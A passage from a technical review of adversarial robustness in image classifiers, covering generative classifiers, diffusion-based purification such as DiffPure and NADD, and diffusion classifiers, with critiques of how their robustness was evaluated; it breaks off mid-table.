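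The method resisted several kinds of attack on MNIST, and many of the successful adversarial examples looked ambiguous to people too. Misclassifying a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 is arguably not a failure of the classifier. The basic version was much weaker against large ℓ∞ changes than against ℓ2 ones, and a variant that first turned each pixel black or white did better against ℓ∞ changes. The search is also slow. Li and colleagues said it needs thousands of random samples and tens of optimisation steps for every class, and considered it hard to scale.

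### Deep Bayes classifiers

Li and colleagues kept the encoder and used only ten samples of z per class. Their "deep Bayes" classifiers score class c as

log [ (1/K) Σ_k p(x, z_k, y_c) / q(z_k | x, y_c) ], with K = 10.

GBZ did best of several models that connect the image x, the label y and a latent variable z in different ways. In GBZ, both the image and the label depend on z alone, so p(x, z, y) = p(z) p(y | z) p(x | z). DFX, a discriminative counterpart, uses the same kinds of network but never models the image.

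Fully generative versions were less than 50% accurate on CIFAR-10, so Li and colleagues started with only its airplane and frog images. They attacked 1,577 test images that every model had classified correctly. Besides FGSM and PGD, they used the momentum iterative method (MIM), which follows a running average of the gradients from earlier steps.

| Airplanes and frogs, ℓ∞ budget 0.05 | FGSM | PGD | MIM |
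|---|---|---|---|
| DFX (discriminative) | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GFZ (generative, image depends on y and z) | 81.8% | 67.7% | 58.1% |
| GBZ (generative, image depends on z only) | 87.1% | 83.9% | 71.5% |

The gap between the two families is very large, and Li and colleagues checked whether masked gradients could explain it. Transferred examples and an attack that estimates gradients from the output scores both fooled the generative classifiers less often than white-box attacks did. The score-based attack left GBZ with 95.2% accuracy. Li and colleagues concluded that gradient masking was unlikely.

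Their tables give some reason to doubt this. On MNIST at a budget of 0.2, GBZ kept 57.4% accuracy under PGD but only 27.4% under MIM. The likely cause is the random sampling of z, which makes every gradient noisy. MIM uses a running average of the gradients, which smooths out some of the noise that plain PGD follows. An attack in the appendix computes the loss separately for each sample and adds the results, much like EoT, and it cut the PGD figure from 57.4% to 35.5%. Judging by the paper's own attacks, plain PGD therefore overstated the robustness of GBZ, the best deep Bayes classifier, by about 20 to 30 points on MNIST.

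Li and colleagues also tried rejecting images with a low p(x, y), using a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images. On MNIST, a PGD attack that ignored this detector caused undetected errors on 14% of all images, and an attack that also tried to evade it raised that to 22%. The first attack fooled GBZ on 42.6% of images, and the detector missed about a third of those. The second fooled GBZ on only 28.8%, but the detector missed more than three quarters of those. Li and colleagues concluded that an attacker could not beat the classifier and the detector together, because attacks that evaded the detector fooled the classifier less often, but they did so even though undetected errors became more common.

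### Adding features from an ordinary network

To classify all of CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues ran each image through VGG-16, a standard pretrained convolutional classifier. Their generative classifier then modelled the probability of the features from one VGG-16 layer instead of the pixels. In the table, GBY is a variant in which the distribution of z depends on the class, and DBX is a discriminative model that uses the same features.

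| CIFAR-10 classifier | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 93.59% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| DBX, 9th convolution layer | 93.21% | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| GBZ, first dense layer | 92.55% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| GBY, 9th convolution layer | 88.33% | 18.1% | 3.2% |
| GBZ, 9th convolution layer | 91.76% | 38.3% | 24.2% |

The last two columns give the lower of the PGD and MIM results at two ℓ∞ budgets, one below and one above the usual 8/255. Modelling features from the middle of the network apparently gave much more protection than modelling those near its end. If the figures in the last row were right, GBZ would be in the same range as the adversarially trained ResNet-18 described earlier, which kept 49% at 8/255 and 12% at 16/255. But these attacks did not average over the random samples, and the same omission had already inflated GBZ's MNIST score.

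Tramèr and colleagues chose deep Bayes as one of the thirteen defences in their 2020 audit. One reason was that many researchers expected generative models to be more robust, and another was that this one was so complicated to evaluate. For each class and each sampled z, it adds up four quantities:

score = −(reconstruction error) − (label error) + log p(z) − log q(z | x, y).

The defence averages the exponentials of its samples' scores and takes the logarithm, which lets the highest-scoring sample dominate. An attacker who targets every term at once gets a noisy, unhelpful gradient. Tramèr and colleagues got around the defence with a simple attack that targeted only the most important parts.

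Li and colleagues did not claim that their classifiers would resist every attack, and they described a weakness of the VGG version. That version classifies images by their VGG features, so an attacker might find a small change to the pixels that makes those features typical of the wrong class.

### Why likelihood training neglects the label

Small networks do not fully explain the low accuracy on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues mention a much deeper generative model, a conditional PixelCNN++, whose clean accuracy was 72.4%, far below that of ordinary classifiers.

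Training a generative model to maximise the likelihood of images penalises it very little for getting the class wrong, as Ethan Fetaya and colleagues explained in 2019. A good generative model of CIFAR-10 needs about three bits to encode each of an image's 3,072 values, or roughly 9,200 bits in all. Knowing which of ten equally common classes the image belongs to can save at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. A model that ignores the label therefore loses less than 0.04% of its training score, and it can gain more by predicting the background pixels 0.1% better.

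"Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models" found that likelihood-based classifiers could be robust on MNIST, but that their robustness broke down entirely on CIFAR-10. It also proved that even a nearly perfect generative classifier is not guaranteed to detect adversarial examples. When a model classifies cats and dogs, for example, the class can depend on differences in density that are tiny compared with the effect of the image's other features.

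### Invertible networks and JEM

Later designs gave the label more influence. Radek Mackowiak and colleagues (2021) trained an invertible network on ImageNet, a far larger task than earlier generative classifiers had attempted. An invertible network f turns an image into a list of the same number of values without losing any information, so the exact probability of an image is computable and needs no ELBO:

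log p(x | y) = log N(f(x); μ_y, I) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The first term is a Gaussian centred on a point μ_y that belongs to class y, and the second corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Training balances the likelihood of the image against classification accuracy, which addresses the problem that Fetaya and colleagues found. The network was easier to interpret than a ResNet-50, but it did not fully stop the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which looks for the smallest change to an image that causes an error.

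The formula suggests why. The correction term is the same for every class, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. When the classes are equally common, the network picks the class with the highest value of μ_y · f(x) − ½‖μ_y‖², which is what an ordinary linear layer on top of f would compute. Generative training may shape f differently, but the decision rule doesn't limit how fast f(x) can change as the image changes. The density can still be used to reject unusual inputs, with the difficulties described above.

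Will Grathwohl and colleagues started from the other direction in 2019 with the joint energy-based model, or JEM. They took an ordinary classifier with a score f_y(x) for each class and reinterpreted the scores as a joint density:

p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z, and therefore p(x) = Σ_y exp(f_y(x)) / Z.

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It cancels when the classifier computes p(y | x), so prediction takes one network evaluation, as in an ordinary network. Training maximises log p(y | x), the usual objective, plus log p(x). To raise log p(x), it increases the class scores on real images and lowers them on images the model generates. The model generates these images by taking a series of noisy gradient steps on the pixels, so each training step involves an inner loop much like PGD's.

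JEM counts as a method without adversarial training because no step in that loop is designed to cause a misclassification. It classified well and was harder to attack than an ordinary network, but its training was unstable, and its robust accuracy was low in later tests with AutoAttack.

### The hybrid of Zhao and colleagues

Zhao, Pisu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness*, return to VGG features and report much better results. The paper got this title in a December 2025 revision. The figures below come from the first version, *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification*, which has the same abstract. Pisu, Comert and colleagues (2023) described an earlier form of the design in *Securing Deep Learning against Adversarial Attacks for Connected and Automated Vehicles*.

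The hybrid extends Deep CAMA, a VAE that Cheng Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020. Deep CAMA splits the latent variables into m, for anything an attacker can manipulate, and z, for everything else. It can also adjust part of its network at test time in response to a new kind of manipulation. NeurIPS (2020) accepted the paper, but its published review described the method as essentially a VAE with separated latent variables and questioned how much the causal theory contributed. When Zhao and colleagues tested Deep CAMA on CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was below 50%.

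Their own model describes two inputs, the image x₁ and its VGG features x₂. The causal graph has arrows to both from the class y, the perturbation m and the other factors z:

p(x₁, x₂, y, z, m) = p(x₁, x₂ | y, z, m) p(y) p(z) p(m).

The graph is a poor model of an adversarial attack. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker computes m from the label, the image and the network's weights, yet their formula makes m independent of the label. The graph also represents x₁ and x₂ as separate effects of the same causes, although VGG calculates x₂ directly from x₁.

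The ELBO has the same form as before, with two encoders, one for z and one for m:

log p(x₁, x₂, y) ≥ E_q [ log ( p(x₁, x₂ | y, z, m) p(y) p(z) p(m) / q(z, m | x₁, x₂, y) ) ],

q(z, m | x₁, x₂, y) = q₁(z | x₁, x₂, y, m) q₂(m | x₁, x₂, y).

To classify an image, the hybrid first computes its VGG features. For each class c, it then draws m from q₂ and K samples of z from q₁, and calculates

score_c = log Σ_k [ p(x₁, x₂ | y_c, z_k, m) p(y_c) p(z_k) / q₁(z_k | x₁, x₂, y_c, m) ].

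A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The encoders and the decoder are small networks with two to four hidden layers, and training uses only clean images. Zhao and colleagues compared "shallow" features from the middle of VGG with "deep" ones from near its end.

| Clean accuracy | Shallow features | Deep features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.48% | 93.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.11% | 70.89% |
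| Tiny-ImageNet | 47.34% | 69.35% |

Shallow features made the model more robust, as Li and colleagues had also found. They lowered clean accuracy by less than one point on the CIFAR sets but by 22 points on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The paper's first version reports no attacks on the Tiny-ImageNet models, so it doesn't show whether any form of the design can be both accurate and robust on that dataset.

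On CIFAR-10, the hybrid kept more than 80% accuracy under 30-step PGD at ε = 0.05 and about 50% at ε = 0.1. FGSM lowered its accuracy by less than ten points on either CIFAR set. An ordinary VGG-16 fell below 20% accuracy before ε reached 0.05.

### How large was the attack?

The meaning of these results depends on how Zhao and colleagues measured ε. They write that PGD used the ℓ2 norm. If so, a budget of 0.05 is a tenth of the usual 0.5. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the image, would change each value by less than a quarter of one brightness level, so rounding to ordinary pixel values would erase it. Even 0.2, the largest budget tested, is less than half the usual budget. Keeping 80% accuracy at 0.05 would then be almost no evidence of how the hybrid compares with adversarial training.

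If ε is instead an ℓ∞ budget, 0.05 is 12.75/255, well above the usual 8/255. An accuracy of 80% at that budget would be extraordinary for a VGG network and a few small layers, because it would beat the leaderboard record of 75.28% against a much stronger attacker.

The ordinary VGG-16's large drop in accuracy suggests that Zhao and colleagues measured their attack budgets in ℓ∞. The ordinary ResNet-18 described earlier kept 49% accuracy when an attack could change every value by 1/255, a total ℓ2 length of about 0.22. An ℓ2 attack with a length below 0.05 could concentrate on the most sensitive pixels, but it would probably still be weaker and should not push a similar network below 20%. Zhao and colleagues also say they follow the evaluation of Li and colleagues, who used ℓ∞ budgets from 0.01 to 0.2 and whose VGG-16 dropped to 18.8% at 0.01.

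The FGSM result is easier to believe if the budget of 0.2 was measured in ℓ2. In ℓ∞, that budget moves every value by a fifth of the full brightness range, and Li and colleagues' best VGG hybrid fell to 45.8% under FGSM at that size, so losing less than ten points would be remarkable. Neither norm fits all the numbers well, but releasing the attacked images would show which one was used.

### What the attacks left out

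Zhao and colleagues used only gradient attacks and did not mention averaging over random draws. Since both m and z are random at prediction, each PGD step follows the gradient of one noisy run. Failing to average also inflated GBZ's score on MNIST. The model's class scores also add up errors over thousands of pixel and feature values, so the gap between two classes can easily be large enough for the cross-entropy gradient to vanish. A loss such as DLR would avoid this. The first version of the paper has no AutoAttack results and leaves black-box attacks to future work. The abstract of the journal version (2025) refers to "diverse" white-box attacks without naming them.

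A more direct attack could ignore the generative part during its search. The attacker would pick a photograph from another class, compute its VGG features, and use PGD to change the original image until its features were as close to the photograph's as the budget allowed. VGG has no random steps or unusual components, so its gradients are reliable. The hybrid would then receive features typical of the wrong class, along with an almost unchanged image. Only the model of the raw pixels could still favour the right answer, and pixel-based VAEs are poor at classifying CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues described this weakness in 2019, and the attack would show whether the hybrid has overcome it.

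There is also a gap in the printed method. Training sets m to zero, which reduces the objective to

E_{q₁} [ log ( p(x₁, x₂ | y, z, m) p(y) p(z) / q₁(z | x₁, x₂, y, m) ) ], with m = 0.

The encoder for the perturbation, q₂, does not appear in the training loss, so it is never trained. The weights that connect m to the other networks aren't trained either, because their input, and therefore their gradient, is always zero during training. Yet at prediction the hybrid samples m from q₂ and passes it through those weights. Zhao and colleagues describe no test-time adjustment like Deep CAMA's that could train q₂ and these weights. The prediction formula also omits the ratio p(m)/q₂(m | x₁, x₂, y_c), which is needed to weight the samples of m correctly.

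The code may include a step that the paper leaves out. If the code follows the printed formulas, m is an arbitrary disturbance that changes with the image and the class, and it cannot represent an adversarial perturbation. Its main effect on an attack would be to make the gradients less useful.

### Does interpretability explain the robustness?

Zhao and colleagues argue that their model is robust because it is more interpretable, and offer three measurements. Two of these are the size of the change needed to fool a model and the number of attack steps needed to bring its accuracy down to 40%. Both measure how hard the model is to attack, so they would correlate with robustness even if the model were no easier to understand. The hybrid's accuracy stayed above 40% for all 30 permitted steps of an iterated version of FGSM, but a poorly converging attack would give the same result.

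The remaining measurement, remove and retrain (ROAR), is more independent. It identifies the 30% of pixels that seem most important to a model's decisions, replaces them with the dataset's average colour, and retrains the model. A large drop in accuracy suggests those pixels mattered.

| Model | ROAR score |
|---|---|
| Hybrid, shallow features | 0.7405 |
| GBY, 9th convolution layer | 0.5571 |
| Hybrid, deep features | 0.5393 |
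| DBX, first dense layer | 0.4962 |
| VGG-16 | 0.4828 |
| GBZ, 9th convolution layer | 0.4278 |
| Deep CAMA | 0.2462 |

The shallow hybrid ranks first on both robustness and ROAR, but the other models rank differently on the two measures. GBZ, which Zhao and colleagues call the most robust generative baseline, scores lower on ROAR than VGG-16, one of the two least robust models. VGG-16 and DBX both score higher than GBZ and Deep CAMA, which contradicts the paper's claim that discriminative models score consistently lower than generative ones. Deep CAMA's score is hard to interpret because its accuracy is below 50% and so has less room to fall. Such mixed results from seven models can't show that interpretability causes robustness.

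### Natural shifts are a different test

Interest in generative classifiers has revived because generative models are now much better. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested whether such classifiers rely less on shortcuts, such as recognising a waterbird by the water behind it. They trained diffusion models to classify images and an autoregressive language model, which predicts text one token at a time, to classify comments. The language model needed one network evaluation per class to classify a comment. A discriminative classifier can stop learning once the background gives the right answer for most training images, while a generative one has to model the bird as well.

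Each benchmark in the table measures accuracy either on the group of examples where the shortcut fails most often or on data from a new source. The middle column shows the best result from four discriminative methods.

| Benchmark | Best discriminative | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird type, misleading backgrounds) | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour, confounded with gender) | 68.9% | 69.4% |
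| Camelyon (tissue slides from a new hospital) | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images, later years) | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did better on all five benchmarks, though by very different margins. None of these benchmarks involves an attacker. Li, Kumar and Pathak cite evidence that adversarial robustness does not carry over to natural shifts, and there is no reason to assume that robustness to natural shifts carries over to attacks.

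Their analysis suggests a conflict between the two. On simulated Gaussian data, they found that generative classifiers give more weight to low-variance features, because these match the label most consistently. This helps when a misleading background varies more than the bird does. In the cat and dog example, however, the low-variance feature was fur texture. It received 30 times the weight of head shape, and a change of 8/255 could reverse it.

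## Does cleaning the image with a generative model stop attacks?

Purification uses a generative model to clean the image and a separate, ordinary classifier to label it. The best-known purifier, DiffPure, reportedly kept about 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255, but better attacks have reduced this to about 42%.

### From PixelDefend to DiffPure

PixelDefend, a purifier from 2018, changed the input to make it more probable under a model that predicts each pixel from earlier ones. Defense-GAN, from the same year, replaced the input with the closest image it could produce using a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns random numbers into realistic images. Athalye and colleagues included both in their 2018 audit. In the comparison in *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026), PixelDefend had 95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but kept only 9% under BPDA. Defense-GAN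 was the one defence that the audit broke only partly, in a test on MNIST digits. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, blame the failures of early purifiers on overfitting and on the limited abilities of their generative models.

Diffusion models produce much better images. Weili Nie and colleagues used one in 2022 to build DiffPure, which works as follows:

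1. Choose a noise level t, for example step 100 of 1,000.
2. Mix the input with random noise: x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · n.
3. Run the diffusion model backwards from step t to step 0. At each step the network estimates the noise as n̂ and removes part of it:
   x_{t−1} = [x_t − (1 − b_t) n̂ / √(1 − a_t)] / √b_t + σ_t z.
   Here b_t = a_t / a_{t−1}, and z is a small amount of fresh noise.
4. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

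The weighted-sum classifier from the start of this report shows why the noise level is hard to choose. Each of its 3,072 weights has size 0.01, and an attack at 8/255 shifts its score by 0.96. If a_t is 0.9, the noise typically changes each pixel by about 40 brightness levels, five times as much as the attack. But these random changes mostly cancel and shift the score by only about 0.09, while the attack still shifts it by 0.91. The two shifts become equal when a_t is about 0.08, where the picture has lost almost three quarters of its contrast and the noise typically changes each pixel by about 120 levels.

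Noise alone can't hide an attack without also hiding the object. The diffusion model has to remove most of the attack by replacing the attacker's fine detail with detail typical of real images. If too little noise is added, the model keeps the perturbation as part of the picture, but with too much it may produce a convincing picture of something else. Nie and colleagues proved that clean and attacked images become harder to tell apart as the noise increases, but as Nguyen and colleagues point out, the proof doesn't guarantee that the purified image still belongs to the right class.

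### How DiffPure's accuracy fell

An attack that ignores the purifier is easy to stop. Dai and colleagues found that just converting attacked ImageNet images back to ordinary RGB values restored accuracy to 38.25%. To account for the purifier, an attacker needs the gradient through the whole chain of denoising steps, which normally means keeping every step in memory.

The DiffPure paper avoided this with the adjoint method, which saves memory by estimating the gradient from a second equation solved backwards. The estimate contains errors, and AutoAttack using it left 70.64% accuracy. Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim (2023) recommended PGD with EoT instead. When memory was too limited for the full gradient, they used a surrogate, a version of the purifier with fewer, longer steps. They measured 46.84% accuracy, and the paper on ADBM, a later purifier, measured 45.83%.

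*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) made it practical to compute the exact gradient. Its program saves the image after each denoising step, then recomputes the steps one at a time during backpropagation. Yiming Liu and colleagues (2024) instead let the attacker control the randomness.

| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Attack | Accuracy |
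|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | AutoAttack, estimated gradients | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | PGD, averaged gradients | 46.84% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | PGD, averaged exact gradients | 41.76% |
| Yiming Liu and colleagues, 2024 | Attacker controls the random draws | 16.8% |

Du and colleagues used 510 images, so their figure has a standard error of about two percentage points. Implementation details also affect the results. For example, *TARO* (2026) lists 51.25% for DiffPure under PGD with 20 gradients per step. None of these later results supports the original claim, and all are below the 61% to 63% that Nguyen and colleagues list for adversarially trained networks of the same design under AutoAttack.

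DiffPure does better under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, where its accuracy was 77.65% in tests by Du and colleagues. Networks trained against ℓ2 attacks reach 77% to 79% under AutoAttack. DiffPure matches them without training for either norm, but Du and colleagues attacked it only with PGD, which is weaker than AutoAttack.

Attacks using exact gradients lowered accuracy even more for an older kind of purifier, which takes 1,500 noisy steps towards images to which an energy-based model assigns higher probability. Its reported accuracy was 54.90% under BPDA with EoT. Du and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a smoother version to 6.08%.

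Such failures are common among defences that use extra computation at prediction time. Francesco Croce and colleagues examined a range of these defences in 2022 and found that none significantly improved on fixed defences, and some weakened the network they were protecting.

### Errors in the other direction

When a defence is random, a test that counts an attack as successful after one wrong answer can make the defence look weaker than it is, as with AutoAttack's software. DiffAttack, another attack on diffusion purifiers, reportedly reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%. When Du and colleagues retested the attacked images with new random draws, accuracy was 61.57%.

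They therefore purify each finished image 50 times and average the classifier's outputs. This makes the result nearly deterministic, so an image the classifier gets right in 70% of runs will usually count as correct, and one it gets right in 30% will usually count as wrong. Averaging can raise or lower measured accuracy, depending on the attack's strength. It raised DiffPure's ℓ2 result from 70.00% to 77.65% but lowered its ℓ∞ result from 43.53% to 41.76%.

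DiffBreak, by Andre Kassis and colleagues, also tests purifiers by taking a majority vote over several copies, as Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*. Its attack limits how different the image looks, as measured by LPIPS, rather than how much each pixel changes, so its results can't go directly into the table above.

### Why BPDA misses the target

DiffPure kept 80.39% accuracy with one purified copy and 86.08% with 50 against an attack combining EoT with the usual form of BPDA, which treats purification as the identity function when computing gradients. These figures are about twice its accuracy under attacks that use exact gradients.

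In a July 2026 study of weaknesses that defences share, Wang and colleagues explain the failure by comparing purifiers on clean images. Blurring and JPEG compression keep most of the structure, while diffusion purifiers make large, structured changes. Liu and Wei (2025) measured these changes on CIFAR-10 in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*. The attacked images' average ℓ2 distance from the clean originals was 1.08 before purification and 3.64 after. The purified images also looked less like the originals by a standard measure of visual similarity. A gradient calculated as if purification leaves the image unchanged is therefore a poor approximation for diffusion purifiers.

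Wang and colleagues then attacked a fast diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps and tested the attacked images on other purifiers. They used ImageNet-type images, a budget of 4/255 and an ordinary ResNet-50 as the classifier. With BPDA's approximate gradient, 15.8% of the attacks transferred to DiffPure, compared with 63.6% with the fast purifier's real gradient. DiffPure had classified all these images correctly before the attack, so the real-gradient attacks reduced its accuracy on them to 36.4%, even though they never used DiffPure's gradients or queried it.

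A high score under BPDA is therefore weak evidence that a new diffusion purifier is robust. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports 85.41% on CIFAR-10 under BPDA with EoT, but it also reports 78.53% for DiffPure under the same attack.

### Should the attacker know the random draws?

Liu and Wei argue that even EoT doesn't fully overcome the randomness. EoT finds a perturbation that works against the average of many runs, but the defence then classifies the image with a new set of random draws, so they regard this as a transfer attack. On a DiffPure-style purifier, the EoT perturbations had an average cosine similarity of only 0.17 with the best perturbations for a particular set of draws.

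They therefore used the same random draws during the attack and the test. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 71.9% under ordinary PGD to 23.7%. They call the 23.7% genuine robustness and attribute the rest to randomness hiding the gradients.

But an attacker who doesn't know the draws has a harder problem, and better gradients can't always solve it. Suppose a purifier has two equally likely random settings, and each needs a different change to fool it. An attacker who knows the setting always succeeds, so accuracy is zero. An attacker who has to choose the change first succeeds half the time at best. In general, if c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

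average over r of [min over δ of c(x + δ, r)] ≤ min over δ of [average over r of c(x + δ, r)].

The left side is the accuracy against an attacker who knows the draws r, and the right side is the accuracy against one who doesn't. Part of the gap that Liu and Wei measured may be real protection against an attacker who doesn't know r.

An attacker who knows a classifier's weights doesn't normally know the random numbers the defender has yet to draw. The 16.8% result is realistic if the software uses a fixed or predictable seed. Otherwise, it mainly shows how robust the purifier would be without its randomness.

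Randomness also helps less when the attacker can try again. If an image fools the system in 30% of runs, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one error. The defender can prevent this by averaging many purified copies, but the average is nearly deterministic, and the attacker can estimate its gradient. Du and colleagues measured 41.76% for this averaged system, so their figure is the fairest one to compare with adversarial training.

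### Removing the attack or hiding the gradient?

The DiffPure paper suggested that purification recovers the clean image. This isn't literally true, because the distance to the clean image increases from 1.08 to 3.64. Yiming Liu and colleagues instead argue that the robustness comes mainly from randomness.

Liu and Wei found a second source of robustness. When they kept the random draws fixed, the purifier brought slightly different versions of an image much closer together, reducing their typical distance from the centre of the group from 1.00 to 0.24. The purifier moves the whole group away from the original image but shrinks the differences within the group, including the difference between a clean image and an attacked one.

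A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose real images follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in some direction, and each step moves the input a little way towards more probable images. With step size h, the step multiplies any change in that direction by

1 − h/σ².

If h = 0.008, the process keeps 99.2% of a change along a direction with σ = 1, but only 20% along one with σ = 0.1. It removes most of a change in directions where real images hardly vary and preserves changes in directions where they vary a lot, so an attack that makes the image more like a real member of another class could survive.

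More denoising steps shrink small random changes further, and accuracy rises accordingly:

| Starting noise step | Share of a small change that remains | Accuracy when the attacker knows the draws |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 30% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 23% | 23.7% |
| 150 | 20% | 35.3% |

Liu and Wei also predicted the accuracy without attacking the purifier. They measured how large a change the classifier could withstand on each purified image, and assumed that purification shrinks every attack by the average rate. Their prediction at step 100 was 26.0%, close to the measured 23.7%. When they left out the initial noise and ran only the denoising steps, accuracy rose to 34.9%, so this part of the robustness evidently comes from the denoising, not the added noise.

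Randomness may contribute less than their comparison suggests. The starting 71.9% came from PGD without averaging, and EoT had already lowered it to 59.3%. Du and colleagues attacked a similar purifier with averaged exact gradients and lowered accuracy to 35.48%. The experiments differ, but if they are roughly comparable, randomness adds about 12 points rather than 48.

The diffusion model's training data also matters. Du and colleagues protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with one trained on pictures of food, and the classifier's accuracy under attack was only 7.65%. That purifier is presumably about as random as the others, so randomness can't explain the difference.

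Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, tested purifiers with no randomness, which compress an image with a neural network and then reconstruct it. On ImageNet at 8/255, with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the classifier, the two best methods kept about 21% accuracy when they filled in realistic detail. With less realistic reconstructions they kept 12% and 9%, and JPEG kept 0.24%. Räber and colleagues conclude that realism, rather than masked gradients, makes attacks harder. However, their standard attack used only ten PGD steps, so the true figures may be lower.

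### Newer purifiers

After publishing their attack, Lee and Kim proposed a defence that purifies the image eight times while gradually increasing the noise. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 55.82% under PGD with EoT. Räber and colleagues object that Lee and Kim tested it only with the attack that had broken DiffPure, not with one designed for the new defence.

NADD uses much more noise than DiffPure. To keep the image from drifting too far, it pulls the image towards a random point near the input during denoising. It stops pulling before the last steps, because otherwise the model reconstructs the adversarial perturbation and accuracy falls almost to zero. It also adds fresh noise during denoising.

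| Attack on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | DiffPure | NADD |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA with EoT | 81.45% | 85.24% |
| AutoAttack | 63.06% | 71.09% |
| PGD with EoT, 200 steps | 46.84% | 59.52% |

NADD's robust accuracy is at most 59.52%, the lowest of its three results. Nguyen and colleagues say it outperforms adversarial training under AutoAttack, but under PGD it does worse than adversarially trained networks of the same design, which keep 65% to 66% accuracy. NADD needs fewer than 38 denoising steps, so computing exact gradients was practical on CIFAR-10. Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks designed around its correction step to future work.

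NADD also has a claimed record of 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255. The best adversarially trained network on the public leaderboard reaches 62.12%. NADD's figure was also measured with AutoAttack, which overstated NADD's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 11 points.

Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, try to avoid the compromise over noise by adding more noise to the parts of the image that the classifier relies on most. They tested the method against PGD, BPDA and AutoAttack, using gradients from a surrogate. In later work, Wang and colleagues' transfer attack fooled this purifier on 69.6% of images at 4/255, and Lin and colleagues used the purifier to protect an AI agent that chooses products on web pages. Against attackers who didn't know about the purifier, concentrating the noise made the agent no more robust than using one noise level for the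 whole image.

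## How robust is a diffusion model used as the classifier?

Purification relies on an ordinary classifier to label the image, and whatever remains of the attack can still fool that classifier. A diffusion model can also do the labelling. If it has learned to remove noise from images of known classes, it should predict the noise best when given the right class. In 2024, a classifier built on this idea reportedly beat a leading adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. Its lead depends on a preprocessing step, which a later attack defeated when the step was used with an ordinary classifier.

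### From noise predictions to probabilities

As before, x_t is the image x mixed with random noise n at level t. A class-conditional diffusion model also receives a label y and predicts the noise as n̂(x_t, t, y). In variational autoencoder terms, the noisy versions of the image are the latent variables, the fixed procedure for adding noise is the encoder, and the denoising network is the decoder.

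At each level, the ELBO compares two distributions for the slightly less noisy image: the one that follows from the recipe and the one the network predicts. Both are Gaussians with the same variance, so the divergence between them is proportional to the squared distance between their means. That distance depends only on the error in the predicted noise, which gives

log p(x | y) ≥ −E[ w_t ‖n̂(x_t, t, y) − n‖² ] + C.

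The average E runs over noise levels and random noise, w_t is a fixed weight for each level, and C is a small constant. Call the average error e_y. If all classes are equally common and the bound is equally tight for each, Bayes' rule becomes a softmax of the negative errors:

p(y | x) = exp(−e_y) / Σ exp(−e_y′).

Suppose a model scores a picture of a cat at three noise levels, with these made-up weighted errors:

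| Noise level | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.0 | 6.2 | 7.1 |
| Medium | 4.0 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| High | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| **Average error** | **4.0** | **4.5** | **6.0** |
| **Probability** | **57.4%** | **34.8%** | **7.8%** |

An attacker can get the picture classified as a dog without making it look like one. If a small change raises all three average noise-prediction errors, to 4.9 for cat, 4.6 for dog and 6.1 for ship, "dog" has the lowest error and gets a probability of 50.9%. Unlike a variational autoencoder, a diffusion model has no encoder to attack, but its denoising network can still make larger errors on unfamiliar inputs.

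### The Robust Diffusion Classifier

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, found that attacked images do raise these errors well above their ideal values. They therefore added a step called likelihood maximisation, which adjusts the image before classifying it:

1. Add noise at one randomly chosen level, and measure how well the diffusion model predicts it without any class label.
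2. Compute the gradient of this error with respect to the pixels.
3. Combine it with the gradients from earlier rounds, and move the image in the direction that lowers the error.
4. Keep every pixel value within 8/255 of the input.
5. After five rounds, pass the image to the diffusion classifier.

This is much like PGD run by the defender, with the same budget as the attacker. Lowering the error raises the lower bound on log p(x), so the image should become more typical of real photographs. The limit of 8/255 is a compromise. In tests on 100 images, a smaller limit left the image too close to the attacked version, while a larger one could turn it into a picture of another class. (As printed, the update rule divides the gradient by the sum of its absolute values, which would move an average pixel by at most an eighth of a brightness level over all five rounds. The software presumably divides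 by the average.)

Chen and colleagues call the combination of the two parts the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC). They tested it on 512 CIFAR-10 images with AutoAttack, using BPDA to treat likelihood maximisation as leaving the image unchanged. The plain diffusion classifier doesn't need this approximation. The StAdv attack, in the last column, distorts the image's geometry.

| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | StAdv |
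|---|---|---|---|---|
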